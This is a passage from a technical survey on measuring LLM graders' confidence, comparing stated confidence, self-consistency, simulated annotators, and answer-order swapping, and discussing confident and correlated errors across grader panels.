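The same paper proposes ConfiLM, a grader that uses the confidence of the models under evaluation to improve its verdicts, but does not abstain. For each answer, the method averages the probabilities of all the tokens, turns the average into a phrase such as "highly confident" or "slightly doubtful", and includes the phrase in the grader's prompt. The grader is Llama3-8B fine-tuned on 694 human-labelled comparisons in this format.

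On the Olympics set, ConfiLM reached an F1 score (which combines the precision and recall of the verdicts) of 0.621, compared with 0.582 for the same model fine-tuned without the confidence phrases, 0.536 for the original Llama3-8B and 0.678 for GPT-4o. The gain was largest on writing tasks, where ConfiLM scored 0.723 and GPT-4o scored 0.391. In one example, an answer with low token probabilities gave the wrong date for a rugby match. GPT-4o preferred it for being thorough, but ConfiLM rejected it.

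The phrases themselves improved F1 by 0.039. If F1 is treated as accuracy, that is about nine of the 220 comparisons, so chance could account for much of the improvement. The annotation guidelines also asked the human experts to consider each answer's confidence, which may have biased the labels in favour of a grader that is given this information. When plain numbers replaced the phrases, the fine-tuned model's F1 fell to 0.505, below that of the original Llama3-8B. Without fine-tuning, four of the six general graders, including GPT-4o, did worse when given the phrases.

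## Confidence from asking, repeating and reordering

If a grader's interface hides its token probabilities, the operator can still ask the grader how confident it is, or run it several times and count how often it gives each verdict. If the probabilities are visible, averaging them over several prompts can reveal uncertainty that a single prompt misses. Most of these signals require several grading runs, so they are worth using only if they rank verdicts by how likely they are to be wrong better than a single token probability does.

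### Stated confidence and self-consistency

Stated confidence is a number that the grader writes next to its verdict because the prompt asks for one. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, asked for a whole number $c$ from 1 to 10 and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1:

$$C_{\text{stated}} = \frac{c-1}{9}.$$

A grader can rate its confidence from 1 to 10, and the rating is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A 10 becomes 1, a 9 becomes 0.89 and a 5 becomes 0.44. This takes one call and a few extra tokens. Because the rating is generated text, it may not match the probability of the verdict token. It is also coarse, so a grader that writes 9 for most items gives them all the same score.

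For self-consistency, the operator sends the same prompt several times, with enough sampling randomness for the output to vary. The operator then takes the most common verdict as the answer and its share of the samples as the confidence. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used five samples, which means five calls. Five yes/no verdicts can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the confidence is always 1.0, 0.8 or 0.6.

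### Seven graders on student answers

The same paper compares these two signals with verdict-token probability. The graders were seven open-weight models with between 4 and 120 billion parameters. They judged whether a student's answer satisfied a rubric item, yes or no, on three datasets:

- RiceChem has 8,392 long answers to four chemistry questions, with 27 rubric items.
- SciEntsBank has 10,804 short answers to 200 science questions.
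- Beetle has 3,559 answers, about ten words each, to 56 questions on electronics and circuits.

The overall average expected calibration error was 0.166 for stated confidence, 0.229 for self-consistency and 0.235 for token probability. Stated confidence had the lowest error on all three datasets, for both small and large models. The table gives averages for the four large models (70 billion parameters and up). Its last column shows the largest share of verdicts that a threshold could accept with at most 10% of the accepted verdicts wrong.

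| Dataset | Signal | Calibration error | AUROC | Coverage at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Stated confidence | 0.150 | 0.612 | 3.8% |
| RiceChem | Self-consistency | 0.218 | 0.563 | 0.0% |
| RiceChem | Token probability | 0.250 | 0.644 | 0.0% |
| SciEntsBank | Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.639 | 31.0% |
| SciEntsBank | Self-consistency | 0.198 | 0.550 | 0.4% |
| SciEntsBank | Token probability | 0.215 | 0.657 | 19.8% |
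| Beetle | Stated confidence | 0.156 | 0.635 | 16.6% |
| Beetle | Self-consistency | 0.249 | 0.539 | 0.1% |
| Beetle | Token probability | 0.262 | 0.618 | 1.2% |

On RiceChem and SciEntsBank, token probability ranked errors better than the best-calibrated signal, with a higher AUROC despite a much larger calibration error. All the AUROCs are low, between 0.54 and 0.66. The small models did worse still, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.59 and coverage of at most 9.4%.

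Self-consistency failed because the graders' verdicts rarely changed when a question was repeated. Of the five-vote samples, 89.5% were unanimous, 6.1% split 4–1 and 4.5% split 3–2. Average confidence was therefore 0.97, but about 74% of the verdicts were right. This gap of 0.23 accounts for nearly all of the calibration error of 0.229.

The strictest threshold on five votes accepts every unanimous verdict, which is about nine in ten of all verdicts, so coverage can't fall below about 90%. The error rate among unanimous verdicts is roughly 24%, estimated from the average accuracy and AUROC, compared with 26% for all verdicts. A 10% error target therefore can't be met.

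Token probability has no such limit, and it had the highest AUROC of the three on RiceChem, but its coverage there was also zero. A few errors at the top of the confidence ranking are enough to reduce coverage to zero.

Stated confidence's lead in calibration matters less than it seems. The paper reports raw scores, and anyone with enough labelled items to set a threshold could also use those items to correct confidence that is too high on average. Even a constant confidence equal to the grader's accuracy, which can't rank grades by reliability, would have had a better Brier score. For the large models on SciEntsBank, the constant would score 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.17, against 0.183 for stated confidence. The constant would also beat the average Brier score in all 18 combinations of dataset, model size and signal.

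Among individual models, GPT-OSS-120B had the best stated confidence, with an average calibration error of 0.100 and an AUROC of 0.668. Setting its reasoning effort to low, medium or high made almost no difference. Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of only 0.527 on RiceChem. The highest AUROC was 0.728, for the token probability of Qwen3-80B-Instruct on SciEntsBank. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-80B had better-calibrated stated confidence than the Instruct version on the long chemistry answers, but worse on both sets of short answers.

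Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend using stated confidence to decide which automatic grades to accept. Their results support it over voting, which costs five times as much. But 86% of the stated and token-based confidences were above 0.8, so a threshold that sounds strict may withhold very few grades. In their best runs, limiting errors to 5% meant accepting between 11% and 20% of the grades.

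### More ways to use five samples

With more than two possible grades, the samples contain more information than the majority's share. Entropy and the gap between the shares of the two most common grades can then rank verdicts differently by certainty, as they can with token probabilities over three labels.

*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 such measures. Fourteen models, from a 1.6-billion-parameter chat model to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, graded answers to 14 questions in essay writing, science and the teaching of mathematics, on scales of 0–3 or 0–4. Each model graded each answer five times. Four of the measures count the grades, and the other ten compare the written rationales by shared words, by embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) or by whether one rationale entails another.

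Entropy over the grades had the best average rank for AUROC, 4.7 out of 14, followed by the majority grade's share at 4.8. The best measure based on rationales used plain word overlap and averaged 7.0. A version of semantic entropy came last, at 10.0. Rationales for a 2 and a 3 are about the same question and the same student answer, so a measure of meaning may not distinguish them well.

An average rank of 4.7 is better than the middle rank of 7.5 but far from first. The order changed little with prompt style, more with the model, and most with the question. On the two public datasets, it reversed between models: counting grades worked better for StableLM 2, the weakest grader, while comparing rationales worked better for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest.

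Li and colleagues attribute this to the stronger model's more coherent rationales. Ties could also contribute. If a strong grader returns the same grade five times for most answers, counting gives those answers the same confidence score, and only small differences in wording can rank them.

The benchmark averages ranks, so the top-ranked measure could still have a low AUROC. It also leaves out stated confidence and token probability, so entropy could be the best measure computed from five samples and still be worse than asking the model once for its confidence. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the previous study, in which self-consistency performed poorly.

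Repeated sampling looks much better in question answering. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) took five samples from each of four models on 130 prompts. The error rate was 9.5% when all five samples agreed and 61.6% when they did not. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 across the models.

Part of this success comes from 30 prompts that ask for output in a specific format, such as a sentence without digits. For these prompts, a program checked whether each sample met the constraint, and the signal was the entropy of the pass/fail results. The AUROC was 0.96, but a team that can run this check already knows which samples are wrong. The AUROC was 0.68 on arithmetic questions and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions.

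That is still better than the 0.54 to 0.58 for self-consistency in grading. A model guessing at an arithmetic problem can give many different numbers, but a grader that misreads a rubric item will probably misread it the same way in every sample. With only two labels, its errors then look just like its correct verdicts. Arana and colleagues counted 101 errors, of which 40 were unanimous. For the graders of student answers, the same rough calculation as before suggests that about four in five errors were unanimous.

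### Letting the model apply the threshold

A grader that can state its confidence could also be told what an error costs and left to decide when to abstain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with ten models, though on question answering and not on grading. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −λ, and the prompt stated the penalty. Answering with confidence $c$ then earns $c - (1-c)\lambda$ on average, which is at least zero when

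$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

This is Chow's rule again, with losses measured relative to a correct answer. Abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + λ points. At a penalty of λ = 10, the model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident.

The models' abstention rate and stated confidence changed little as the penalty varied from 0.1 to 100. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference. Graders also seem to underuse an explicit "conflicting" label.

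Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold outside the models, using the confidence the models had stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved every model's score at penalties of 10 or more. On a penalty-adjusted scale, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17.

All ten scores were still negative, while a system that never answered would have scored zero. The stated confidences were so inflated (calibration error of 0.47 to 0.85) that too many wrong answers passed even a strict threshold. An external gate is therefore better than an instruction to be careful, but the cut-off should come from labelled items rather than from the formula applied to raw confidence.

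### Simulated annotators

Repeating one prompt reveals only errors that depend on random sampling. Other methods change the prompt between calls, so they can also catch verdicts that depend on irrelevant details of the prompt.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, imitate a panel of people. Each simulated annotator is the same model with a different set of worked examples in its prompt, labelled by one real annotator. With $N$ annotators and a set of $K$ examples $E_j$ for annotator $j$, the confidence is the highest average probability of any verdict $y$:

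$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, E_j).$$

If five simulated annotators assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40 to answer A, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.70. The method needs token probabilities and $N$ calls, usually five, each with a longer prompt.

GPT-4-turbo used this method to compare pairs of AlpacaEval chat responses and pairs of TL;DR summaries. The table also includes a control with randomly labeled examples.

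| Signal | Calibration error, AlpacaEval | AUROC, AlpacaEval | Calibration error, TL;DR | AUROC, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Random labels contain no information about people's preferences, yet they produced most of the improvement in calibration on both datasets and most of the improvement in ranking on AlpacaEval. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from averaging over varied prompts. On TL;DR, the gain in ranking was smaller, and nearly all of it depended on real labels. Using majority labels instead of individual ones worked nearly as well, which is convenient for datasets with one label per item.

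The signal was also somewhat related to human disagreement. On the Chatbot Arena items that the resulting gate withheld, an average of 81.5% of human annotators chose the majority answer, compared with 90.2% on the items it accepted. Adding more simulated annotators helped only a little. In a system that also passed items between three graders, going from one to five simulated annotators raised coverage from 60.9% to 63.2% but more than quadrupled the cost.

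### Arguing for every verdict

Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether the grader can be talked out of its verdict. For a task with $n$ possible verdicts, the procedure has four steps:

1. For each possible verdict, tell the grader that it is the correct one and ask for an assessment that supports it. This takes $n$ calls.
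2. Put each assessment back into the grading prompt as if the grader had written it unprompted, and read the probability of each verdict. With every pairing in a separate prompt, this takes $n^2$ calls.
3. Arrange the probabilities in a table, which the paper calls a confusion matrix, with a row for each verdict and a column for each assessment. Average each row.
4. Label the verdict "low uncertainty" if exactly one row average reaches a threshold and that row is the verdict the grader originally chose. Label everything else "high uncertainty".

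Suppose a yes/no grader gives "yes" a probability of 0.97 after reading an argument for "yes" and 0.89 after reading an argument for "no". The average is 0.93, so "yes" passes a threshold of 0.8. If the second probability is 0.07 instead, the grader is following whichever argument it has just read. The average is then 0.52, which is below the threshold.

In addition to the original verdict, the method takes 6 calls for a yes/no verdict and 30 for a five-point scale. It also needs token probabilities, even though the paper's title includes "black-box".

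With Llama-3-70B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 91% of the low-uncertainty verdicts were right, compared with 50% of the high-uncertainty ones and 78% overall. The uncertainty label did little to separate right verdicts from wrong ones on a five-point scale for news summaries, where the same model was right 26% of the time with low uncertainty and 24% with high.

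For graded feedback on a five-point scale, all three models in the study got every low-uncertainty verdict right, but fewer than 10% of their verdicts were low-uncertainty. Wagner and colleagues also tuned the threshold separately for each dataset and model, which tends to inflate the results. A signal that needs 30 extra calls would have to do much better than this on a five-point scale to justify them.

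### Showing the answers in both orders

Graders that compare two answers often favour one position. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, build a signal that takes this into account with only two calls. The grader sees the pair once in each order. Let $p_{\text{fwd}}$ be the probability that it prefers answer A when A comes first, and $p_{\text{rev}}$ the probability that it prefers the same answer when it comes second. Bidirectional Preference Entropy is the entropy of their average:

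$$\bar p = \tfrac12\,(p_{\text{fwd}} + p_{\text{rev}}), \qquad s(x) = -\bigl[\bar p \log \bar p + (1-\bar p)\log(1-\bar p)\bigr].$$

The final verdict is A if $\bar p$ is above one half and B if it is below.

Suppose the grader prefers A with probability 0.95 when A is first and 0.30 when A is second. The mean is 0.625, so the verdict is still A, but the entropy is 0.95 bits, close to the maximum of 1. The entropy from the first order alone would have been 0.29 bits, making the verdict look safe. Sampling the first order five times would not have helped much, since all five verdicts would be A about 77% of the time.

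Averaging loses some information. A grader that is consistently uncertain, giving A a probability of 0.625 in both orders, gets the same score as one that favors the first position and gives A two different probabilities that average 0.625. The difference doesn't matter for deciding whether to abstain, but an operator who wants to repair the prompt should keep both probabilities.

Badshah and colleagues tested four graders on human preferences from MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties. The AUROC was higher than for token probability in one order in all twelve combinations. The gain was as large as 0.07 for Qwen2.5-14B, but at most 0.01 for Llama-3.1-70B. Accuracy also rose in every case, for example from 75.7% to 80.7% for Qwen2.5-7B on RewardBench, because the second order sometimes overturned the first verdict. (Both this signal and simulated annotators come from papers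 that also build statistical guarantees on error rates.)

### Why the rankings of signals differ

The next table gives the range of AUROC values in the three studies that compared several kinds of signal.

| Study | Stated confidence | Token probability | Several calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, large models | 0.61–0.64 | 0.62–0.66 | 0.54–0.56 (self-consistency) |
| Jung and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo | 0.55 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.72–0.76 (simulated annotators) |
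| Badshah and colleagues, four graders | 0.45–0.50 | 0.66–0.80 | 0.69–0.82 (both orders) |

Some of the disagreement arises only because the studies emphasise different measures. Badshah and colleagues found that stated confidence had the lowest calibration error in seven of the twelve combinations, so it would rank first by the measure that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues emphasise. But its AUROC was below 0.5 in eleven of the twelve.

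Stated confidence was somewhat useful for ranking judgments on rubric items, but of little or no use for preferences between two answers. This may be because a rubric item gives the grader something definite to check, whereas a preference depends partly on the raters' taste. The studies also used different models and prompts, which could also explain the difference.

Methods with the same name can also differ in detail. Badshah and colleagues tested simulated annotators on two of their graders and got AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.69, below plain token probability in all six comparisons. Jung and colleagues had found the opposite, but they averaged the annotators' probabilities, while Badshah and colleagues used the share of five annotators who agreed. Counting votes turns the confidence of 0.70 in the example above into a 4–1 vote. It also allows only three values, which brings back the ties that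 made self-consistency weak.

A signal that changes the verdict also changes which items count as errors. Simulated annotators and the two-order method both raise accuracy, so their AUROC is calculated over a different set of errors from the AUROC for token probability. A fairer way to choose between them is to compare the error rate among accepted verdicts at the same coverage and number of calls, using labelled items from the grader's own task.

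## Graders that are wrong with high confidence

Repeated sampling and entropy measure how much a grader's verdict varies, so they miss a mistake that the grader makes in every sample. A false belief or a bias towards longer answers can cause such a mistake.

### Variance and systematic error

Suppose people give a long, padded essay 6 points out of 10, and two graders score it five times each.

| Grader | Scores | Mean | Variance | Mean squared error |
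|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 8, 6, 5, 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

Each grader's first score for the essay is two points off. Grader A's scores vary between samples, so four more samples reveal the problem, and their average corrects it. Grader B gives extra credit for length every time, so it always scores the essay 8 instead of 6. The variance and entropy of its scores are zero, as they would be if the essay deserved an 8.

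For a grader's score $S$ and a human score $t$, the expected squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(S-t)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[S]-t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(S).$$

Repeated sampling estimates the variance. The other part, the squared bias, depends on $t$, so estimating it requires a human score, however many samples are drawn from the grader. Token probabilities have the same limitation because they describe the distribution that the samples are drawn from.

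Besides length, a grader may favour a certain style, answers in a certain position, or text that resembles its own. False beliefs also cause consistent errors. A grader that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will mark "Canberra" wrong every time.

Models can also be confidently wrong about things they know. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. They then asked the same questions in a new setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the ones the model now got wrong. They measured confidence by token probability, by the probability gap between the top two tokens and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still had confidence above it.

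For one Mistral model, the confident errors in two different settings overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size, so they were not random noise. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions made their errors more confident. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The models date from 2024 and were answering questions, not grading, but the result suggests that an irrelevant line in a grading prompt could cause a confident error on an item the grader would otherwise get right.

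### A floor under the error rate

Confident errors limit what any threshold can achieve. Let a share $m$ of all items have the highest confidence value, and let $e$ be the error rate among them. A threshold has to accept all of these items or none, since they are tied. If it also accepts a further share $a$ of items, with error rate $r$, the selective risk is

$$R = \frac{m\,e + a\,r}{m + a} = e + \frac{a\,(r-e)}{m+a}.$$

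If the lower-scored items are no more accurate than the top ones ($r \ge e$), the added term is never negative, so $R$ cannot fall below $e$.

A grader might give 900 of 1,000 verdicts its top confidence score, with 20% of those 900 wrong and half of the other 100 wrong. Accepting every verdict gives an error rate of 23%. The strictest possible threshold, which accepts only the 900 top-confidence verdicts, lowers it to 20%. Sending the other 100 to a person catches 50 errors but misses the remaining 180. Accepting a random half of the 900 tied verdicts would halve coverage and leave the error rate at 20%.

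If only 10% of the lower-scored verdicts were wrong, accepting everything would bring the rate down to 19%, but that would mean the signal ranks verdicts backwards. The more useful way to get below the floor is to find another signal that ranks the tied items. The five-vote samples for student answers were close to this case, with about nine in ten unanimous.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) measured how many errors pass a consistency filter. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered finance questions, each repeated in three altered versions. The ten kinds of alteration included reordering the options, paraphrasing the question and adding irrelevant text. A filter that required a consistency of at least 0.8 out of 1 accepted 89.7% of the 23,170 observations and lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but the accepted answers still included 1,213 of the 2,014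 errors.

Raising the threshold to perfect consistency reduced consistent wrong answers only from 5.24% to 5.05% of all observations. These models were answering questions, and the problem could well be larger in grading, as it was with five-vote samples.

### Overconfidence in pairwise graders

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 graders on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other subtly wrong. They measured confidence in three ways: the grader's stated confidence, the majority verdict's share of ten samples and, for eight graders, the probability of the verdict token. GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of the pairs, and its calibration errors on the three measures were 0.39, 0.47 and 0.45. For nine of the 14 graders, the majority's share had a larger calibration error than stated confidence, as one would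 expect if graders repeated their mistakes across samples.

They also propose a measure called TH-Score, which considers only the verdicts with very high or very low confidence. The default bands are above 90% and below 10%:

$$\text{TH-Score} = \left(e^{\,\mathrm{acc}-0.5}-1\right)\times \text{share of verdicts in the bands}.$$

Here $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm and acc is the accuracy within the bands. A grader that does no better than a coin toss there scores zero, and a worse one gets a negative score. GPT-4.1 had 38% of its verdicts in the bands and was right on 83% of them, which gives 15.1. (The published score is 7.55. The published figures are generally about half of what the printed formula gives, which does not affect comparisons between graders.)

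The score combines accuracy and coverage, so it can hide the error rate, which an operator needs to know. R1-Distill-Llama has 59% of its verdicts in the bands and scores 7.01, almost the same as GPT-4.1. But 29% of those verdicts are wrong, compared with 17% for GPT-4.1, so an operator who tolerates 20% errors could use only GPT-4.1. The next table therefore gives the share of verdicts in the bands, followed by the accuracy among them, for three widths.

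| Grader | Above 95% or below 5% | Above 90% or below 10% | Above 85% or below 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1%, 100% right | 38%, 83% right | 74%, 69% right |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 25%, 86% right | 59%, 71% right | 81%, 65% right |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22%, 52% right | 43%, 54% right | 74%, 48% right |
| Mistral-Nemo | 13%, 36% right | 89%, 20% right | 95%, 20% right |

A stricter confidence threshold helps with GPT-4.1 and R1-Distill-Llama, although only four of GPT-4.1's verdicts reach the strictest level. It does little for Llama-3.3-70B, which is wrong on nearly half of its most confident verdicts. So the error rate can stay high under a stricter threshold even when no large group of verdicts shares the highest confidence score.

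Mistral-Nemo's accuracy is about 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The scoring may have counted verdicts that changed with the order of the answers as errors. If so, some of the measured overconfidence is position bias.

### Relevance grading

Search engines use LLM graders to decide whether a passage is relevant to a query. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with the human labels in two standard collections, from 2019 and 2020. With two labels, all four models overrated passages more often than they underrated them. Qwen-3-8B, for example, rated 21% of the 2019 passages too high and 6% too low.

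The researchers then grouped the verdicts by whether they were right and averaged the token probability in each group. A false positive is a passage that the grader called relevant and people did not, and a false negative is the reverse. These are the averages for 2019:

| Grader | True positives | False positives | True negatives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.977 |
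| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.902 | 0.881 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.939 | 0.932 | 0.951 | 0.904 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.991 | 0.986 |

Gemma was slightly more confident in its false positives than in its true positives. In 2020, all four models were more confident in their true positives, by 0.003 to 0.038.

Average confidence on right and wrong verdicts is not enough to support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that confidence is not a useful signal of reliability. If every right verdict had a confidence of 0.98 and every wrong one 0.97, the averages would be nearly equal, but confidence would still rank every right verdict above every wrong one. AUROC measures this ranking directly, and the low values reported for token probability on student answers suggest that the signal is weak but not useless.

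The table shows a problem with using one threshold for both labels. Llama's and Qwen's wrong "not relevant" verdicts were, on average, more confident than their correct "relevant" verdicts. A strict threshold would therefore tend to discard correct "relevant" verdicts before wrong "not relevant" ones. A separate threshold for each label would avoid this.

### Adding more graders

The obvious remedy for one grader's bias is to ask several. If nine graders made independent errors, a unanimous mistake would be extremely rare. How much a panel helps depends on the correlation between the graders' errors. For $n$ graders whose errors have an average pairwise correlation $\bar\rho$, the standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent graders is

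$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\bar\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on classifying the logical relation between two sentences, using 1,000 items that each had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine models provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 effective votes. Even an unlimited number of graders with that correlation would provide only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

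The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. All nine models agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, almost none of those verdicts would have been wrong. Agreement was still informative, since the panel's overall error rate was 28%, but no threshold on its vote count can bring the error rate below 9.1%.

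Hard items make graders' errors coincide even if the graders have nothing else in common. Kohli simulated independent votes with separate error rates for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. The simulation explained only 6.8% of the gap between the actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent votes. With ten levels of disagreement instead of three, it explained 13.5%.

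More accurate graders are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared graders on human-preference pairs from RewardBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders. The errors of five small open models had a correlation of only 0.20, but those models averaged 66% accuracy.

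Mixing strong and weak graders gave the most independent evidence but not the most accurate verdicts. A panel of six frontier models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent graders, and its majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs. The majority vote of three frontier models alone was right on 93.3%. The effective number of independent graders measures how much the votes vary together, and is a poor guide to which panel to use.

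*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, of 71 models answering the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after controlling for company.

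Confident errors matter most for a gate, and Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined them in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities over the permitted answers and write no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales and compared them with the verdicts of three LLM graders that cost 29 to 325 times as much.

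The LLM graders gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. Independent errors would have produced an estimated 50%, based on how often each LLM grader gave that wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider, the observed rate was 86.5% and the estimate was 48%. Replacing the LLM graders with each company's more expensive model lowered the rate of repeated wrong answers only to 95% for Jev and 80% for the Decider.

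Not all of these were clear mistakes. In the datasets with several raters per item, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. On such items, the graders may agree on a defensible reading that the average human rating didn't support. The same caution applies to Kohli's data, which was chosen to include many items that divided the annotators.

Counting votes also discards the graders' reasons. Tian and colleagues try to use those reasons in LLM-as-a-Fuser, where one model reads several graders' verdicts, confidence scores and explanations, then returns a final verdict with its own confidence score.

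| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | TH-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 77.4% | 0.118 | 17.52 |
| Majority vote | 80.0% | 0.108 | 12.58 |
| Best weighted vote | 81.7% | 0.085 | 13.08 |
| Qwen3-235B as fuser | 86.3% | 0.064 | 17.38 |

Qwen3-235B was the best of twelve fusers. It overruled the majority correctly on 34 pairs and wrongly on 12. The other graders' input improved its accuracy but not its TH-Score, the paper's own measure of the confident verdicts.

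The result also depended heavily on the fuser, and only four of the twelve beat a plain majority vote. GPT-4o overruled the majority wrongly on 112 pairs and correctly on 6, ending with the same 49.7% accuracy it had alone. Mistral-Nemo had the largest reported gain, 47 percentage points, but its final accuracy of 67.4% was well below that of a majority vote. A team would need labelled items to find out whether its own fuser beats a majority vote.

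### Finding confident errors

The most direct method is to have people label a random sample of the accepted verdicts. In the example with 1,000 verdicts, people who check only the 100 flagged items learn nothing about the 180 errors among the other 900. If they also check 100 of those 900 at random, they should find about 20 errors, which gives an estimated error rate of roughly 20%, plus or minus 8 points. Reading those errors may also reveal a pattern the team can correct in the prompt, such as too much credit for long answers.

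Zhang and colleagues recommend doing this on a small labelled sample before trusting a consistency filter in a new field. They also suggest reporting the error rate among accepted items, the share of all errors that the filter accepts, and the share of those errors that stay identical under every change to the input. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose how to combine several graders, though simple majority voting usually did about as well.

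Probes are items whose correct verdict is known in advance. Yu and colleagues added the text of the query to the start of passages that both people and the grader had judged irrelevant. Repeating a question does not answer it, so the correct verdict was still "irrelevant". Gemma gave most of these passages the highest relevance score, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant. Such probes are easy to produce in large numbers, but each one tests only for a bias that somebody has thought of.

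Changing the input in a way that should not affect the verdict can reveal an unreliable grader without any labels. Yu and colleagues also had their graders choose the more relevant of two passages, showing each pair in both orders. The preference flipped on 24% to 45% of the pairs, and in about three quarters of those cases the grader's confidence was above 0.95 both times. When the preference did not flip, it was right 85% to 93% of the time.

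Graders picked the wrong winner in both orders for between 4% and 10% of all pairs, and swapping the answers can't detect these errors. The consistent errors in the finance experiment are the same kind. Changing the input exposes a bias only if the verdict depends on what changed, so swapping can reveal position bias but not a factual error about the subject.

A grader with false beliefs needs outside evidence, such as a reference answer, a document or the result of running a program. Kim and colleagues tested grading without such evidence by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This counted a wrong answer as correct whenever the first model had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the first. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Krumdick and colleagues with 1,200 expert-marked responses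 to business and finance questions. Without a reference answer, the graders agreed with the experts mainly on questions the graders could answer correctly themselves.

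## What reasoning before the verdict does to confidence

Many grading prompts ask the grader to reason in writing before it states a verdict, and reasoning models do this by default. This written reasoning, called the reasoning trace, usually reaches a conclusion, which the verdict token then repeats with a probability near 1. Another trace for the same item might have led to the opposite verdict with an equally high token probability, so some confident errors would disappear if the grader ran again.

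### One trace out of many

Write $x$ for the item, $r$ for a reasoning trace and $v$ for the verdict. The grader's probability of returning $v$ is an average over all the traces it could write:

$$p(v \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(v \mid x, r).$$

An operator who runs the grader once sees one trace, and the verdict token gives only $p(v \mid x, r)$ for that trace.

Suppose a grader marks a student's proof. In 60% of its reasoning traces, it decides that a step is missing and returns "fail" with a token probability of 0.99. In the other 40%, it accepts the proof and returns "pass", also at 0.99. The overall probability of "fail" is 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.01, or about 0.60, yet every run gives a confidence of 0.99. If the human label is "fail", about two in five of these runs are wrong.

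Entropy separates the part of the uncertainty that the token reveals from the part it hides:

$$H(v \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_r\bigl[H(v \mid x, r)\bigr] + I(v; r \mid x).$$

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty about the verdict that remains after the grader has written a trace. The second is the mutual information between verdict and trace, which measures how much the verdict depends on which trace the grader writes. The identity is the definition of mutual information, rearranged. For the proof, the total uncertainty is 0.97 bits, of which 0.08 remain after the trace and 0.89 depend on it. The token reading is one sample of the quantity averaged in the first term and doesn't measure the second term.

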